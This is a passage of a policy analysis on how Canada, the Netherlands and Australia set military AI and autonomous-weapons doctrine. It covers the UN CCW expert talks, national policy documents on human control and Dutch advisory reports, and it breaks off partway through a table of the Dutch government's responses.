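# How middle powers set military AI doctrine without frontier capabilities: Canada, the Netherlands and Australia

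## Middle powers, military AI and the UN talks on autonomous weapons

Canada, the Netherlands and Australia use artificial intelligence in their armed forces, but no company in any of the three builds the most capable AI models. Their governments still have to decide what their forces may do with the weapons and software they buy. Doctrine, in the broad sense, is the written principles, policies and procedures on how a force may acquire and use a capability. Doctrine on military AI comes partly from national ministries, partly from allies and suppliers, and partly from international law. States have spent more than a decade discussing the law on autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva.

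### Three customers of the frontier

A middle power is a state with real diplomatic and military weight that cannot set the terms of world politics alone. Writers use the term for quite different countries. Soliman (2025), in *The Strategic Imperative of Inclusion*, uses it for Turkey, South Korea, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Turkey, at least, influences military AI by selling it. Its drone maker Baykar has signed export agreements with 35 countries. Canada, the Netherlands and Australia, by contrast, buy their most advanced systems, mainly from American firms. Australia and the Netherlands fly the American F-35 fighter, and Canada has ordered it.

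All three also belong to alliances that the United States leads. Canada and the Netherlands are founding members of NATO. Australia has had a defence treaty with the United States since 1951, and in 2021 it joined AUKUS, a technology partnership with the United States and Britain. All three regularly take part in the UN talks, but they have not always taken the same side, which is much of the reason for comparing them.

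A country without frontier capabilities lacks the means to develop the most advanced AI models and the computing base they need. Firms in the United States and China hold most of both. Such a country can still write good software, but it buys or rents much of the underlying technology. Ariga (2026), in *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart*, describes where American allies get it. In 2025 Washington set up a programme to sell "full-stack American AI technology packages" abroad, which include cloud infrastructure, data pipelines, models and applications. Military platforms create a similar dependence, since F-35 buyers rely on software, data and logistics that the United States controls. Ariga worries that allies may field systems that never went through the safeguards and legal reviews they publicly support. The Netherlands has some leverage over other countries' supply chains because it dominates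 advanced chipmaking equipment, but it has no frontier model.

### Autonomous weapons and decision support

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes these systems in much the same way. UN texts call them lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS.

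Such weapons are not new. Many warships, including Canadian frigates and Australian destroyers, carry the Phalanx, an American radar-guided gun for last-ditch defence against missiles. Once the crew switches it to automatic mode, the radar searches for fast incoming objects, the computer works out which of them threaten the ship, and the gun fires without anyone approving each shot. In 2012 Human Rights Watch and the human rights clinic at Harvard Law School described close-in guns of this kind as "automatic" and treated them as forerunners of more autonomous weapons. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025) notes that the autonomous weapons of that time had raised no great legal or ethical concern, particularly among the public. A weapon that spends hours looking for vehicles or people in a town is a much harder case than a gun that shoots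 at missiles over open water.

A decision-support system is software that helps people find, rank or choose targets or actions but does not itself apply force. NATO has one called Maven, from the American company Palantir. It combines satellite images with other intelligence and identifies possible targets, and officers decide what to do about them. The distinction between the two categories therefore depends little on how much AI a system contains. The Phalanx dates from around 1980 and needs no machine learning, whereas Maven uses a good deal of it but does not fire weapons.

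International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to the use of both autonomous weapons and decision-support systems. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, call off an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military gain (proportionality), and take feasible precautions to spare civilians. These duties fall on people, whatever machine they use. With decision support, an officer may approve a long list of suggested targets at a few seconds each, and so make the decisions in name only.

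The UN's expert talks cover only autonomous weapons. States discuss other military uses of AI elsewhere, for instance at the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits, which the Netherlands began in 2023. Blanchard and Goussac think governments may be missing a chance to connect the two debates, since both concern the role of people in decisions to use force.

### The convention and its consensus rule

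The talks take place under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty. Its main text holds general provisions, including the procedure for adding new rules, and the bans and restrictions are in annexed protocols. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists five protocols, which cover weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, lasers designed to blind, and explosive remnants of war. States adopted the blinding-laser protocol in 1995, before anyone had used such a weapon, which is a precedent for acting early.

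Any party may propose a further protocol, but each state chooses which protocols to accept. In July 2023, 119 of the convention's 126 parties (it now has 128) had joined the first protocol and 97 had joined the fifth. A sixth protocol, on autonomous weapons, would likewise bind only the states that joined it.

The parties decide by consensus, which in practice means that any one state can block a decision by objecting. When the parties planned their 2019 discussions, a large majority of the 88 states taking part wanted ten days of talks on autonomous weapons. Russia alone got that down to seven, according to UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN and favours a ban. On paper, Canada has the same power to block as Russia. But no state can pass a proposal over an objection, so a middle power that wants new rules has to find wording that its opponents will tolerate.

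States could also pursue a treaty through a vote in the UN General Assembly, or outside the UN, as they did for anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008). Most governments have still kept the talks in the CCW. Blanchard and Goussac, who interviewed diplomats from every UN regional group, report that this is partly because a few states, mostly Western, accept no other forum for the subject and supporters of a treaty do not want to lose them.

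Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts, or GGE, has done this work. The group is "open-ended", which according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, means that all CCW parties, observer states, international organisations and campaign groups may take part. It has spent years trying to define the weapons under discussion. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, a working draft, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention.

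### From the first talks to the 2023 mandate

Human rights advocates brought the issue of autonomous weapons to governments. In 2012 Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic called for a treaty against "fully autonomous weapons". In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, urged states to declare national moratoriums. Later that year, at the suggestion of Brazil and France, the CCW parties agreed to hold an expert meeting. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records three such meetings, in 2014, 2015 and 2016, after which the parties created the GGE.

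The GGE on LAWS agreed substantive reports in both 2017 and 2018, but states disagreed about what the reports should lead to. UNA-UK noted in 2018 that Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States opposed any work towards a new treaty or even a political declaration.

In 2019 the group produced its best-known result, eleven guiding principles. In short form they are:

- (a) International humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons, lethal autonomous ones included.
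- (b) Humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines.
- (c) Interaction between humans and machines should ensure lawful use. How much of it a weapon needs, and of what kind, depends on factors such as the operational context and the weapon's characteristics.
- (d) States must ensure accountability, including through a responsible chain of human command and control.
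- (e) A state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.
- (f) States should consider physical security, hacking, proliferation and the risk that terrorists obtain the weapon.
- (g) Risk assessment and mitigation belong in design, development, testing and deployment.
- (h) States should consider how the technology could help them comply with the law.
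- (i) Policymakers should not treat the technology as if it were human.
- (j) Policy measures should not hold back peaceful uses of autonomous technology.
- (k) The CCW offers an appropriate framework for the issue.

Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019), by Richard Moyes, is scathing about most of these principles. Article 36 is a British campaign group named after Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to check new weapons for legality and is the basis for principle (e). Moyes argues that (a) settled nothing, since no state had claimed the law did not apply, and that (e) merely repeats the existing duty. He is kinder to (c), which he sees as a useful placeholder for more substantial work. He also criticises working papers from Britain and Australia for losing the question of human control in a broad system of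 bureaucratic checks. Moyes writes as a campaigner, but it is hard to dispute his main point that a government could accept all eleven principles without changing how its forces operate. That November the CCW parties endorsed the principles by consensus but, as the Arms Control Association reported, could not agree to begin a formal process towards a legal instrument.

The talks then stalled. Boulanin's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems* describes how Russia, with India and Cuba, opposed most of the GGE's draft report in 2021, so the Belgian chair could issue it only as a personal summary. That December, sixteen states, including the Netherlands, complained that the consensus practice was being abused, but did not name Russia. The first session of 2022 opened within weeks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and spent two of its five days on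 whether it could meet.

The written proposals of 2022 nevertheless show where the three countries stood:

| Proposal | Backers | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Principles and good practices | Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | Existing law is enough; states add voluntary measures to help them comply |
| Two-tier approach | Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden | Prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest |

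Under the two-tier approach, states would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law, and place limits and requirements on all others. Neither paper expressly called for a treaty, although other groups of states did. The two papers were also closer than they look, because the United States said that its list of good practices was compatible with a two-tier structure. The 2022 report reflected none of this convergence. After objections from Russia, Cuba and, to some extent, India, the group could agree only that it should "intensify" its consideration of the proposals.

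In November 2023 the parties met again and failed to reach consensus even on confirming their rules of procedure. They did agree a new mandate for the expert group, the GGE. Under the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2023), the GGE was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording was a compromise. The group had to agree on the contents of an instrument but not on a treaty text, and the instrument could be either a legally binding protocol or a political declaration. The group also had to work by consensus, so each state kept its veto.

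The parties gave the GGE ten days of meetings a year and told it to report to the 2026 review conference. They reserved the chair for the Eastern European group, but Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, became chair and led the drafting. The GGE adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to the chair's account to the United Nations (2026). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that in November opposition from the United States, Russia and others kept the parties from ordering treaty negotiations, and that the experts will continue in 2027 and 2028 with the legal form of any agreement undecided.

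### What a middle power can decide

A Canadian, Dutch or Australian defence ministry that wants rules for military AI therefore works inside limits that other people have set, and has some chance to move them. Which parts of its doctrine can such a state decide for itself, which does it take from others, and where does it change what others do? The answer may differ for each of the channels through which doctrine takes shape:

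- national policy documents and ministerial directives
- advice from experts outside government
- legal review of new weapons
- procurement, including the terms a buyer can set for suppliers
- rules and standards from allies
- drafting in the GGE, above all from the chair
- coalitions for and against negotiating a treaty
- the REAIM summits and resolutions of the UN General Assembly

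## What Canada, the Netherlands and Australia have written into policy

Canada, the Netherlands and Australia have written quite different policies on military AI. Australia has published the most detailed account of how people keep control over a weapon. The Netherlands has given the most thought to which weapons to prohibit. Canada has one sentence on lethal force that, read literally, is stricter than anything in the Australian or Dutch texts. The documents are easiest to compare on three questions: what counts as an autonomous weapon, what human control requires in practice, and whether existing law is enough for the country's own forces.

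### Who writes and clears the texts

The Dutch foreign and defence ministers jointly sign the cabinet's position on autonomous weapons and send it to parliament as a letter. The fullest version, the Dutch government's *Brief van de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2022), dated 17 June, responds to advice from two official advisory bodies. The defence ministry writes its AI strategies on its own. The first was the four-year *Defensie Strategie Data Science en AI 2023-2027*, and an internal ministry note shows that it took eight months to get from the state secretary, the junior minister, to parliament. Officials gave the state secretary the text on 10 October 2022, worked in the resulting comments and submitted it to both ministers on 9 November. After briefings in December and April 2023, which led to more changes, the ministers sent it to parliament on 8 June with the Dutch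 Ministry of Defence's *Brief van de Minister en Staatssecretaris van Defensie* (2023) as the cover letter.

Canada's main text is *The Department of National Defence and Canadian Armed Forces Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), by the Department of National Defence. Its foreword carries the names of the chief of the defence staff and the deputy minister, the department's most senior civil servant. The strategy was public by 12 March 2024, when Griffiths (2024) discussed it on a Canadian naval website. The department does not decide Canada's position on a treaty alone, because Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, leads on arms control.

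Australia's current text is the Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026). The department released it in March 2026, although its copyright line is dated 2025, and Cyber Daily's *ADF outlines its AI responsibilities as it weighs up benefits* (2026) covered the release on 19 March. Australia's positions at the UN involve more departments. Its delegation to the 2019 GGE came from Foreign Affairs and Trade, the Attorney-General's Department and Defence, and included lawyers from the last two, according to the list of participants (United Nations, 2019).

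### What counts as an autonomous weapon

None of these documents contains a definition that the country's own forces could apply. The Australian department instead defines AI, using the definition of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Under that definition, an AI system infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The policy's duties therefore apply to software that draws inferences, whether it guides a missile or schedules repairs. A gun such as Phalanx, which follows fixed rules, is a borderline case. The policy's one short passage on weapons covers legal obligations.

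The Canadian department also starts from AI, which it describes as a computer's ability to do "things that are normally associated with human cognition". Under robotics and autonomous systems, it lists surveillance by remotely piloted aircraft, route planning for bomb-disposal robots and the detection of cyber threats, but no weapons. It left "general AI", meaning a system that can do any cognitive task as well as a person, out of its strategy because experts disagreed about whether anyone would ever build one. Two years later, the Australian department expressly included frontier models in its policy.

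The Dutch ministers explained in more detail why they would not settle on a definition. In 2022 states had not agreed on one, or on where partial autonomy ends and full autonomy begins. The ministers argued that a broad definition in a treaty might outlaw weapons the Netherlands relies on, naming the Goalkeeper, a Dutch-built ship's gun of the same kind as Phalanx, and the Patriot air-defence missile. A narrow definition might cover almost nothing. So they wanted to ban autonomous weapons that cannot be developed and used in line with international law, and to regulate the others. The Netherlands backed this two-tier approach at the UN in the same year.

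A ban drawn this way would take little away from a government that reads existing law honestly, because a weapon that no one can use lawfully is already unlawful. Its value lies in making the law specific, and the ministers said they wanted to spell out the rules that already apply, for instance in a new CCW protocol. They also said Dutch forces and their allies should be able to study fully autonomous weapons that an adversary might field, even ones that break international law.

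### Australia's system of control

Without a definition, the policies rely mostly on human control. Australia explained its approach in a 2019 working paper for the GGE on a "system of control", which it submitted alongside a 2018 paper, according to Digital Watch's report of the session, *UN GGE on LAWS*. The best explanation is in *Bridging the Legal Gap Between Principles and Standards in Military AI* (2024) by Lauren Sanders, a legal researcher at the University of Queensland and former Australian Army legal officer.

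Sanders starts with a soldier firing a rifle. The soldier pulls the trigger, but a good many people have already controlled that shot. A government decided to buy the rifle. Testers checked that it performs as expected, and lawyers that this performance meets legal standards. Instructors taught the soldier to use it and explained its limits, and commanders set out when the soldier may fire. The 2019 paper applies the same thinking to autonomous weapons and arranges the controls in nine stages, which may stretch over decades. The main controls come in roughly this order:

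1. The government sets strategic priorities in white papers, reviews and AI strategies. These guide what the forces acquire and the broad circumstances in which they may use it.
2. Designers decide what the weapon will be able to do and which limits to build in.
3. Engineers test, evaluate, verify and validate it.
4. Lawyers review it before it enters service.
5. Operators train on it and learn where it fails.
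6. Commanders issue rules of engagement, which state when forces may use force, and targeting directives for the particular deployment.
7. Someone decides to use the weapon.
8. After the action, the force evaluates what happened and feeds the result back into all the earlier stages.

On this view, a person does not have to control the weapon at the moment it strikes. Sanders concludes that, with the right design choices and limits on deployment, a fully autonomous weapon could lawfully carry out lethal strikes with no human intervention after the decision to deploy it. Whether an attack is proportionate depends on the military value of the target and the danger to civilians, and both change with time and place. If a weapon cannot assess them well enough, its programmers or commanders can bar it in advance from strikes that require that assessment.

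Sanders thinks the approach is useful but unfinished, and that its two strengths are also weaknesses. It is easy to understand and adopt because it largely describes how a modern military already buys weapons and authorises force, but a ministry could therefore adopt it without changing anything. It also extends control over the whole life of a weapon, so everyone involved can assume that someone else is responsible for ensuring legality.

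The larger gap is that the system contains no standards. Testers can count how often a bullet hits a target at a given distance, but for an autonomous weapon someone has to decide how reliably the software must recognise the objects it may strike, whether it can tell when to abort because something else has come within the blast radius, and which legal judgements a machine may make at all. Sanders reports that people from the Australian government, universities and defence industry agreed at a conference in Queensland that the system now needed this detail. Sanders is far more sympathetic to the paper than Moyes of Article 36 was, but identifies much the same gap.

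### What the 2026 policy adds

The 2026 policy partly fills that gap, mainly on who answers for a system. The Australian Department of Defence requires all military AI, from research to decommissioning, to be lawful, follow a set of principles, and have controls proportionate to the risk. Under the principles, an identifiable official must answer for every outcome, and designers must make it possible to detect and correct unintended bias and harm. People must be able to trace how inputs lead to outputs. Staff must consider the system's effects on humans, and the system must work reliably for well-defined uses, with provision for failure.

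The department adapted these principles from Australia's general AI ethics framework and the 2024 policy for AI across government. InnovationAus' *New govt AI use policy mandates accountability* reported that the 2024 policy exempted the whole defence portfolio and the intelligence agencies. So until 2026 Australia had presented a theory of control abroad but had published no AI principles for its own forces.

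The main new measure is the Accountable Officer. At each point in a system's life, one named official, such as the manager in charge of that capability, is accountable for it. When the system passes to the next stage, for example from purchase to entry into service, the outgoing officer must document the transfer and explain the system's risks, limits and controls to the successor. Officers remain accountable for tasks they delegate. This directly addresses Sanders's worry that responsibility is lost in a long process, although the policy does not cite the 2019 paper.

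The department is much less specific about control. The Accountable Officer must choose an appropriate "control model", a description of how the user and the system interact. The examples range from direct human oversight to "Machine-Machine-Teaming", in which systems work with other systems. The department calls human judgement "central" to responsible use, but it doesn't require a particular control model for lethal force or a person's approval for each attack. It also sets no thresholds for accuracy or reliability. For weapons, staff must seek legal advice as early as possible on whether and when to hold a legal review.

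An accountable officer may also be unable to stop the weapon. The department's examples of the role are capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities, who work far from the battlefield. The commander who launches a weapon remains accountable for that decision, as every official does for their own part. But a policy can guarantee that someone will answer for an attack even if nobody could have prevented it.

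### Dutch policy: judgement that depends on the situation

Dutch policy requires people to keep "meaningful human control", a phrase the ministers also declined to define. In the 2022 letter, the Dutch government said it is essentially about human judgement in the use of a weapon. Humanitarian law places its duties on the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack, so they need enough control to exercise judgement, for instance to recognise that a person or building has special protection.

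How much control that takes depends on the situation. The ministers compared defence against an incoming missile on the open sea with a chaotic fight in a densely populated area. They accepted their advisers' list of things to look at:

- the type of target
- how long the weapon operates
- the size of the area
- the circumstances
- the conditions for people and machine to work well together

They gave no figures for any of these, and wrote that a fixed definition would not do justice to the complexity of the debate. They also accepted that control can apply at different stages of a weapon's life, including development, which involves companies and research institutes.

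That last point is very close to Australia's system of control, although the two countries backed rival papers in 2022. But the Dutch list concerns the particular attack, and a commander could work through it before a launch, whereas an Australian commander would rely mainly on approvals others gave earlier.

The Dutch Ministry of Defence's 2023 strategy covers data in far more detail than weapons. Its five fields of application are uncrewed autonomous systems, decision support and intelligence, logistics, administration, and safety. Under the strategy, people remain responsible for setting a mission's goals and the legal and ethical limits within which a system works, but the ministry did not promise that they would approve each step. It committed to developing standards for auditing algorithms, documenting how algorithms work, and investing in knowledge about meaningful human control. It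 also expected that AI might require changes to military doctrine. In a debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, during the 2025–26 session, a Christian Democrat asked the minister how the armed forces monitor their use of AI and test whether it complies with humanitarian law.

Since then, Dutch ambitions for military AI have grown faster than the rules governing it. The Ministry of Defence's *Digitale Transformatie Strategie*, published in July 2025, has the motto "combat power through computing power". The ministry says autonomous systems can use AI to make decisions on their own, within ethical and legal limits, much faster than people can. It wants the Dutch armed forces to be among the international leaders in adopting them. The strategy adds no rule on human control beyond those limits. It warns that if the forces fail to keep up with the technology, they have already lost the conflict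 of the future.

The Dutch foreign and defence ministers still hold to human judgement. Their *Brief van de Ministers van Defensie en van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025), of 15 December, lists it with compliance with humanitarian law and proliferation as the questions that military AI raises. It also says that Defence was studying how to carry out the recommendations of an international commission on military AI that the Netherlands had set up.

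A new Dutch government is now responsible for the policy. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Brief van de Minister en Staatssecretaris van Defensie* (2026), dated 24 April, sets the government's defence plans against great-power rivalry and very fast technological change. In *Beleidsbrief ministerie van Defensie*, the defence minister, Yeşilgöz-Zeger (2026), promised parliament a full Defence White Paper before that year's summer recess. The ministry's 2 July letter on uncrewed systems, *Brief van de minister en staatssecretaris van Defensie* (2026), opens with Ukraine and the need for speed. The 2022 position on control may soon have practical consequences. In March a member of parliament asked the ministry about a report that it wanted American uncrewed combat aircraft that make heavy use of AI, and the state secretary replied on 7 April (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Jagtenberg (D66)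 aan de Staatssecretaris van Defensie*, 2026).

### Canada's human in the loop

In its 2024 AI strategy, the Canadian Department of National Defence committed to becoming "AI-enabled" by 2030. Most of the strategy covers how to reach that goal. The department admits that each command was working on AI separately, that there was no roadmap, and that military members with AI skills described their specialism as a career risk. The two projects presented in detail are software that predicts ship engine failures and a chatbot that answers questions about dress regulations.

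The rule on weapons appears in the guiding principles, under the heading that AI should augment human action and decisions, not replace them. Under this principle, human involvement should fit the risk and may be minimal where the risk is low, but "applications involving lethal force must always retain the human in the loop". In ordinary usage, a person "in the loop" has to approve each attack before it happens, while a person "on the loop" supervises and can step in. The department did not say which meaning it intended.

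The literal reading conflicts with the automatic mode of the Phalanx guns on Canada's frigates. The navy could answer that Phalanx is not AI, and the strategy leaves room for that, since it says people no longer count many older technologies as AI. But it would be odd to let a gun fire by itself as long as its software was old enough. Dutch ministers faced the same difficulty and openly named the weapons they meant to keep.

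The department left the detail to later documents. A new AI centre would lead the writing of ethics principles, a risk framework and operating practices, taking into account NATO's principles among others. An office for digital transformation would write an implementation plan with milestones. In the meantime, AI projects had to comply with existing instruments such as the rules of engagement and the targeting cycle, the procedure for selecting and approving targets. The department also noted that some military uses may fall outside the AI policy of the Treasury Board, which sets rules for the civil service. In those cases, the heads of the department's branches and commands have to work out guidance together.

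There is less public evidence of how Canada has carried out the strategy. In September 2024 the defence minister, Bill Blair, repeated its main points at the military AI summit in Seoul, where Canada endorsed the closing document. Global News' *Canada plans to use AI in military* reported that Blair said the technology would not replace humans. *Reflections on Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Defence* (Salt, 2025) reports that a 2025 conference in Ottawa took the move "from implementation to innovation" as its theme. But in 2026 the legal scholar Craig Martin wrote in *Policy Brief on Canada's Position on Autonomous Weapons* that Canada had enacted no meaningful domestic constraints on the military adoption of AI or on the development of autonomous weapons. If that is right, the sentence about the human in the loop is still the main public rule, and because it is in a strategy, it gives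 commanders much less guidance than an order would.

### A drone that loses its link

Suppose a crew launches an armed drone to search for mobile air-defence launchers, a type of target their commander has approved. Jamming cuts the data link. Ten minutes later, the drone's software classifies a vehicle as a launcher. Nobody can see the drone's images, so it attacks or flies on depending on how people programmed it.

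The Dutch Ministry of Defence describes daily jamming in Ukraine that knocks out drones and networks, and Ukrainian units that respond by switching frequencies or flying drones on fibre-optic cables. It also describes Ukraine's operation "Spider's Web" of 1 June 2025, in which 117 drones attacked Russian air bases, including some more than 4,000 kilometres from the front. Operators steered the drones over the local mobile network, but over such distances the signal arrives too late for precise control. With AI, the drones could partly fly to the target and attack by themselves.

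In Australia the answer depends on what people did before the launch. Applying the system of control, one would check whether:

- testers had tried the recognition software with the link down
- the legal review covered attacks without supervision
- the crew knew how the drone behaves when it loses contact
- the rules of engagement allowed such an attack in that area and at that time
- the drone could abort if, say, a bus pulled up beside the launcher

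Under the 2026 policy, an Accountable Officer would also have accepted the risks in writing and chosen a control model that covers a lost link. The drone may attack if all of this is in order, but it should not if the reviewers considered only supervised attacks.

A Dutch commander would look more at where the target is. A launcher is military equipment, and much easier to tell apart from civilian objects than a lorry carrying soldiers. In an empty area, the commander's judgement at launch still holds a few minutes after the link breaks. In a town it may not, because people move and the launcher may have parked beside a block of flats. The Dutch criteria therefore favour an attack in the empty area and weigh against one in the town. For cases in between, the published policy leaves the forces to decide how many minutes and how many square kilometres are too many. The ministry does at least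 require them to practise regularly for the loss of connections.

Canada's rule gives the quickest answer. With the link down, no human is in the loop in the ordinary sense, so the drone must not attack. One could argue that the commander who approved the type of target was already in the loop, but then the word "always" adds very little, since a person approves every weapon's use at some point. A drone crew follows its rules of engagement, however, so the strategy would affect the outcome only if the people who write those rules, or who specify the drone's software, took the sentence literally. The strategy could also put Canadian units in an awkward position beside an ally whose drones do attack after losing contact. The department foresaw this kind of problem when it told operational authorities to check that AI from allies fits Canadian law and policy.

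### Whether existing law is enough

Australia treats existing law as sufficient to govern its own forces' use of military AI. The Australian Department of Defence's 2026 policy defines lawful use as compliance with domestic law and existing international obligations, and proposes no new ones. This is in line with Australia's earlier positions. *Australia Out of the Loop* (2020), by SafeGround, an Australian group that campaigns against autonomous weapons, reported that the government considered a ban on these weapons premature while acknowledging considerable risks. The list of good practices that Australia backed at the UN in 2022 was also based on the view that existing law is sufficient.

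In its 2022 letter, the Dutch government sorted countries into four groups: those that think the law is sufficient, those that want it clarified but will not commit to a ban, those that want a ban on fully autonomous weapons and rules for the others, and those that want to prohibit a large number of autonomous weapons. The ministers wrote that the Netherlands had long belonged to the second group, but that they now accepted in full their advisers' recommendation to work for a ban. They thought it important that the states developing such weapons join the ban, so that it would be feasible and effective. In December 2025 the government took the same view of any new mandate for the GGE. The proposed ban would not cover the Goalkeeper or the Patriot, and the Dutch forces would lose none of the weapons that the letter names. It would mainly restrict what they buy in the future.

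Canada's defence department requires AI to comply with Canadian and international law and intends to work with other countries on standards and norms, but it does not discuss a treaty. Martin describes Canada's wider position as "studied ambiguity". Canada has declared support for a ban on fully autonomous weapons and contributed working papers to the GGE on algorithmic bias and on how to build rules from humanitarian law. Yet it has avoided concrete support for negotiating binding obligations.

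Martin wants Canada to drop the ambiguity, mainly because it would have to give up little. The GGE's rolling text closely matched Canada's existing statements on meaningful human control and humanitarian law, and by March 2026 more than 70 states were willing to negotiate from it. Martin also argues that the technology is advancing faster than diplomacy, citing reports of AI targeting and barely supervised weapons in Gaza, Libya, Ukraine and Iran.

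Martin still finds the Canadian posture "understandable". The defence strategy does not address the subject. The department does want Canadian forces to share a common operating picture with allies that are moving quickly on AI, so as not to lose "credibility and relevance as a fighting force". Marijan (2021), in *Charting the way forward*, a report by the Canadian disarmament group Project Ploughshares with funding from the defence department, had predicted that Canada might come under pressure to conform to its partners' positions at the UN. The United States, the most important of those partners, opposed treaty negotiations in November 2026. It is a reasonable guess that Ottawa has kept its position vague to avoid choosing between that ally and the ban it says it supports.

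Critics are right that Canada's position on a treaty is ambiguous. Its wording on lethal force is clear enough, but there is no public sign of how the armed forces apply it. The review conference did not force a decision on a treaty, so Canada can keep its current position while the experts talk for another two years.

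## How experts outside government influence policy

Canada, the Netherlands and Australia have no frontier AI company to consult at home, but their governments can draw on other experts. The Netherlands has international lawyers and defence laboratories, and Canada has some of the scientists who developed modern machine learning. Australia's defence department employs its own researchers and pays for others at universities. How much experts influence policy depends a good deal on how they reach ministers. Dutch law obliges ministers to respond to their official advisers, Canadian experts have mostly had to campaign, and in Australia the defence organisation itself ran the discussion. An expert's idea that later appears in a policy is weak evidence of influence, because ministries often hear the same idea from several people. The evidence is stronger when a government names its source or changes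 its position soon after the advice.

### The Dutch duty to reply

Dutch ministers have two standing advisory bodies on questions like autonomous weapons. The Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV) covers human rights, security, development and European integration under the *Wet op de Adviesraad internationale vraagstukken* (Staatsblad, 1998). The Advisory Committee on Issues of Public International Law (CAVV) has had its present name since 1920 and a statutory basis since 1998, according to the CAVV (2017). Both can also write reports on their own initiative.

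Article 24 of the Netherlands' general act on advisory bodies, reproduced in the Eerste Kamer's *Kaderwet adviescolleges*, requires ministers to tell both houses of parliament what they think of policy advice within three months, or to explain the delay. They may reject the advice, but they have to do so openly.

In April 2015 the Dutch foreign and defence ministers sent the AIV and the CAVV five questions, one of them about the moratorium that the UN rapporteur Christof Heyns had proposed. Dutch forces were not developing fully autonomous weapons and had no plans to. The two bodies' answer that October, *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), relied on a distinction between two decision-making "loops". The narrow loop covers only selecting and attacking a target. The wider loop is the whole targeting process, in which people set the objective, choose the weapon, program the types of target and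 decide to launch. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that searches for enemy radars and attacks them, leaves people out of the narrow loop but not the wider one.

The advisers accepted such weapons as long as people made an informed decision to launch them. They used the term "fully autonomous" only for machines that would do everything, including setting the military objective. They did not expect such machines to exist for decades and could not see why a state would want one.

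The advisers called a moratorium "inexpedient and unfeasible" because much of the software was civilian, states had no common definition, and inspectors would struggle to find a weapon that consists largely of code. Only five states had supported a moratorium or ban in Geneva that April: Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan. The advisers saw no need for new law, but they wanted states to write a guide to interpreting the existing rules.

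In its reply of 4 March 2016, the Dutch government adopted both the working definition and the idea of the wider loop. The Dutch peace organisation PAX objected fundamentally in *Killer robots het kabinet ziet het probleem niet* (2016). It wanted people to keep control of selecting and attacking targets, not just to influence the programming and the moment of activation, and called for a ban on weapons without such control. Members of parliament from GroenLinks, the green party, also wanted a ban, and thought the government should insist on at least a person "on the loop". The government replied, in a written exchange with the Tweede Kamer, that it rejected fully autonomous weapons in advance, and that other autonomous weapons were under meaningful human control if people used them responsibly.

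The 2015 advice shaped Dutch policy for six years. In July 2021, responding to a paper on autonomous weapons by Salima Belhaj, an MP for the liberal party D66, the Dutch government told parliament that its position rested largely on the 2015 advice and that it would review that position once a new report appeared. The defence minister repeated the point about the 2015 advice on 7 December 2021, in the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Brief van de Minister van Defensie* (2021). The Canadian and Australian records contain no comparable acknowledgement.

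### The 2021 advice and the ministers' answer

The government had asked for the new report in June 2020. The request, AIV's *Advisory request Autonomous weapon systems* (2020), refers to the advisers' own suggestion that they revisit the subject after five years. In the resulting report, *Autonomous weapon systems* (2021), AIV and CAVV dropped their objection to a ban and urged the government to pursue one on fully autonomous weapons, mainly because military investment had grown since 2015. On the law, they argued that a weapon acting without any human involvement cannot itself apply distinction, proportionality and precaution, so nobody can use it lawfully, and that states should write this into a new CCW protocol. But they also wanted the Netherlands to invest in semi-autonomous weapons, over which people keep some control, because its armed forces would need them.

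The advisers' idea of full autonomy had changed too. In 2015 they considered Harpy acceptable because people decided to launch it. In 2021 they called a weapon fully autonomous if it selects and engages specific targets without human involvement. Read literally, that definition could include Harpy. But when they explain why such weapons are unlawful, they describe systems that learn their own rules, which Harpy does not do.

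The ministers received the report on 8 December 2021. On 15 March 2022, a week after the three months had run out, the Dutch government told parliament that it needed until mid-April to coordinate its answer between departments. The answer came in a letter on 17 June, in which the foreign and defence ministers went through the ten recommendations in turn (Hoekstra and Ollongren 2022, English version).

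| AIV and CAVV's recommendation | Answer by Hoekstra and Ollongren |
|---|---|
| 1. Pay more attention to autonomous weapons | Accepted; research and experiments with partners were already under way |
| 2. Pursue a ban on fully autonomous weapons | Accepted "in full", with a ban aimed at weapons that cannot comply with international law |
| 3. Take a more active part in making rules for semi-autonomous weapons | Accepted, together with number 5 |
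| 4. Urge states to put legal reviews of new weapons into national law; publish the results; give the Dutch review committee a coordinating role | Accepted in part: no compulsory full publication, a free choice of legal form, and no coordinating role |
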